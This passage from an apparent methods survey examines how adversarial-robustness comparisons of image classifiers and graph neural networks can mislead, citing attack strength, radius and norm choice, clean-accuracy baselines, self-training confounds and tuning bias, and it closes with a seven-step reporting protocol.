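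The stronger attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA, which computes gradients using a simpler substitute for an operation that obstructs them. The stronger attack on the neural ODE added adversarial examples made on the base network. The apparent gain disappeared in all four cases. The AutoAttack records for MeanSparse on ImageNet and under ℓ2 may also be too high because the attack was too weak.

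Testing each defence against the attack it trained on makes the comparison unfair. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small MNIST networks against three one-step attacks, each at five strengths. When they tested each network against its own training attack, the networks trained against what they call the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy and so looked the most robust.

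That attack was easier to resist. At the same ε, it lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points, while FGSM lowered it by 23.2. FGSM moves every pixel by ε, within the limits of the pixel range. The other attack divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies by ε, so only pixels with the largest gradient move the full distance. Both attacks stay in the same ℓ∞ ball, so they test the same threat model, but FGSM is the stronger test. Under FGSM at the largest ε, the network trained against the weaker attack lost 72.1 points of accuracy, and the FGSM-trained network lost 32.6.

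Ismalej and colleagues propose also measuring how far an attack moves a network's internal representation of an image. The FGSM-trained networks were the most stable by this measure too. It may help to explain a defence, but it does not replace robust accuracy, because a representation can move a long way without changing the network's answer, and a small move across the decision boundary can change it.

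Wang and colleagues instead rank networks without attacking them, scoring each network by how well the pattern of its input gradient lines up with the edges in a picture. With ten unlabelled pictures, the score ordered about 84% of pairs of networks the same way as PGD or AutoAttack did, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is accurate enough to screen a large collection of models but not to settle a close comparison, and the score might well be wrong for a network with misleading gradients.

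### Radius and norm

Even a perfect attack at one radius measures robustness only at that radius. Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack rankings over a range of radii. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places. A method that leads at 8/255 may therefore trail at 4/255, and readers can't see this if a paper reports only the customary radius.

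The choice of norm can change the ranking more. Scionis and colleagues also ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences by the area under each robustness curve. Two of them were ResNet-18 networks from the same source, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ2 attacks. In the table, ℓ1 limits the sum of the absolute changes and ℓ0 limits how many places in the picture may change:

| Norm used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
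|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 19th | 16th | 13th | 9th |
| ℓ2 | 5th | 2nd | 1st | 12th |

Neither network is simply the more robust one, and the architecture is the same in both rows.

The area under the curve avoids choosing a single radius, but it still reduces the curve to one number. Two networks can have the same area even if one is strong only against small changes and the other only against large ones. The full curve is more useful to someone who knows which attacks to expect.

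### Clean accuracy

A method can raise robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, or the reverse, so a fair comparison reports both. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 83.08% and 41.80%. MixedNUTS ranks lower on robust accuracy, but many users would accept losing 0.9 points there to gain 7.9 points of clean accuracy. The comparison also favours MixedNUTS because it uses two networks and extra data.

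Wang and colleagues handle differences in clean accuracy by attacking only the test images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly, so all the networks start at 100% accuracy. But these tend to be the easier images, and the selection depends on which networks are compared, so adding one inaccurate network can change the scores of all the others.

*VanillaBench* measures more directly how much clean accuracy is lost in training for robustness. For each of 186 robust models, it subtracts a standard-trained reference model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. The gap depends heavily on the reference. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, it averages −12.0 points against the best standard model of any design, but −7.6 points against a standard model with a matching architecture. The smaller gap is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the larger one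 also includes the benefit of a better architecture.

The matching is only approximate. Of the 184 matched models, 94 are compared with a "proxy", a related architecture with a published accuracy. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16 is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. That is lower than the 96.0% reference for WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, so using this proxy probably understates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training.

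Whether robustness appears to have reduced the clean accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2 depends on the baseline. The model's clean accuracy is 95.51%, which is 0.17 points above its proxy but about half a point below the 96.0% reference.

Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the average gap on CIFAR-100 from −17.5 to −14.0 points. But only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have exact matches, and these may differ from the rest in other ways besides the quality of their references. An exact match has the same architecture, but its training recipe and data can still differ because the reference accuracies come from different papers and software libraries. For ImageNet architectures in torchvision, the gap may also be too small because *VanillaBench* uses the original training recipe instead of a newer one that gives better accuracy.

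The remedy is to train the standard and robust versions side by side, with the same architecture, images and tuning effort. This would also provide R(a, t₀), which *VanillaBench* does not report.

### When another ingredient does the work

The clearest case of misplaced credit comes from graph neural networks. These classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbours. An attacker adds or deletes edges to cause mistakes. Earlier work reported that adversarial training made these networks more robust, but its training procedure also included self-training, in which one network labels the unlabelled nodes and a second learns from both those guesses and the true labels.

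In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training by training networks with neither, either one alone, or both. Self-training produced most of the robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. These results held across several architectures, datasets and attack strengths.

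Self-training helped so much because the training graph already contained the test nodes, without their labels. The first network labelled them before any attack, and the second network could memorise its predictions. Gosch and colleagues point out that a defence could even store the whole clean graph and substitute it for whatever graph it receives at test time. No attack would then affect it, and it would lose no clean accuracy. They also trained a flexible network that came close to this, with almost constant accuracy under severe attacks.

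Keeping the test nodes out of training removes the shortcut. In that setting, adversarial training did help, provided the architecture could make use of it. Standard graph networks combine information from neighbours by a fixed rule. Gosch and colleagues used networks that learn how much weight to give neighbours at each distance, so training could reduce the influence of edges an attacker might change. In these networks, an attack lowered accuracy about a quarter as much after adversarial training as after standard training. This dependence on architecture is the kind of interaction shown in the constructed example.

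The threat model in previous studies also needed correcting because it limited only the total number of changed edges. In one citation graph, a 5% limit allowed 798 changes, while the average node had fewer than six edges. An attacker could replace all of a node's neighbours, and the node's original label might then no longer apply. Gosch and colleagues added a limit on changes to each node's edges.

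### One shared recipe or the best recipe for each architecture?

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark built around controlled comparisons. One part trains 49 ImageNet architectures with the same settings, including data augmentation. The other keeps the architecture fixed and varies more than ten training techniques, such as the optimiser, label smoothing, pretraining and adversarial training. The tests include nine adversarial attacks, each at three strengths, as well as natural corruptions and differences in how software decodes and resizes images.

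Among networks with comparable sizes and shared settings, transformers were the most robust to adversarial attacks and convolutional networks the least. But convolutional networks were the most robust to natural corruptions and software differences. None of the five most robust networks under AutoAttack was among the five with the highest clean accuracy.

This design is much better than comparing published weights, but it has two weaknesses. One is its score, which is 1 minus the attack success rate. If that rate covers only pictures the network classified correctly before the attack, a less accurate network can score higher even when its robust accuracy is lower. For example, a network with 60% clean accuracy that keeps 60% of its correct answers under attack scores 0.6, while a network with 80% clean accuracy that keeps 50% scores 0.5. Their robust accuracies are 36% and 40%.

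The other weakness of a shared recipe is that it may suit some architectures better than others, in which case that fit accounts for part of the measured difference. In Tang and colleagues' results, four of the five networks with the highest clean accuracy were convolutional, which may partly reflect the settings they chose.

When Pang and colleagues compared activation functions with the default weight decay of 0.0005, ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh performed much worse than ReLU. With a value ten times smaller, ELU reached 52.08% accuracy under PGD, 1.5 points behind ReLU. Using the default for every function would have made ELU look far worse than it is. They kept the default for GELU, which scored 52.21%, so a different weight decay might have improved it too.

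The alternative is to search a stated set of recipes for the best one for each architecture, then compare the resulting values of R(a, t). This is closer to what a practitioner wants to know, and the tie between DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with GELU came from this kind of comparison. But it no longer isolates the architecture, because the recipes differ as well.

Comparing the best result from each architecture favours the one with more runs. Suppose two architectures and all their training recipes are equally good, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, and the best of 3 only about 0.8, so the architecture with 20 runs would appear to lead by about a point. Researchers spend more effort on their own method than on the baseline, so this bias usually favours the new method.

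Comparisons with a shared training recipe and with a recipe tuned for each method are both worth reporting. If A beats B in both, the case for A is strong. If A wins only with its own recipe, the claim should be about A combined with that recipe. A shared recipe is the better starting point for claims about intrinsic robustness, since the definition of R(a, t₀) fixes one recipe. Tuned recipes matter more when choosing a system to use.

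### A reporting protocol

A study that compares architectures or training methods can avoid most of these problems by doing the following:

1. State which of the four claims is at issue, and publish the complete recipes. These include the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, batch size, number of epochs, rule for choosing the checkpoint, all real and generated data, and the computation used.
2. Train every architecture with both the standard and the adversarial recipe, on the same pictures. Report clean and robust accuracy for every combination, and the interaction as well as any average effect.
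3. Give every combination the same number of tuning trials from the same set of options. Choose the settings on validation pictures, then retrain with new random seeds before using the test set. Include the results for one shared recipe.
4. Train each combination several times and report the spread. If one run varies with a standard deviation of s and there are n runs per combination, the average architecture effect in a two-by-two comparison has a standard error of s/√n, and the interaction has one of 2s/√n. With s = 1 point and five runs, these are about 0.45 and 0.9 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many runs.
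5. Plot robust accuracy against ε. Start at radii small enough for standard-trained networks to score well above zero, because otherwise the floor effect hides any difference in intrinsic robustness. Continue until accuracy falls to zero, which also helps to reveal gradient masking.
6. Repeat the test under several norms, including at least one that played no part in training.
7. Run AutoAttack on every network where it applies, then put equal effort into an adaptive attack on each one, including the baselines. Count a picture as broken if any attack succeeds.

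The full protocol takes a lot of compute, since two architectures, two recipes and five seeds already require 20 final training runs, besides tuning. The curves, norms and stronger attacks require no further training, so a group with compute for only one run per combination can still include them, but it should treat small differences between architectures as unresolved.
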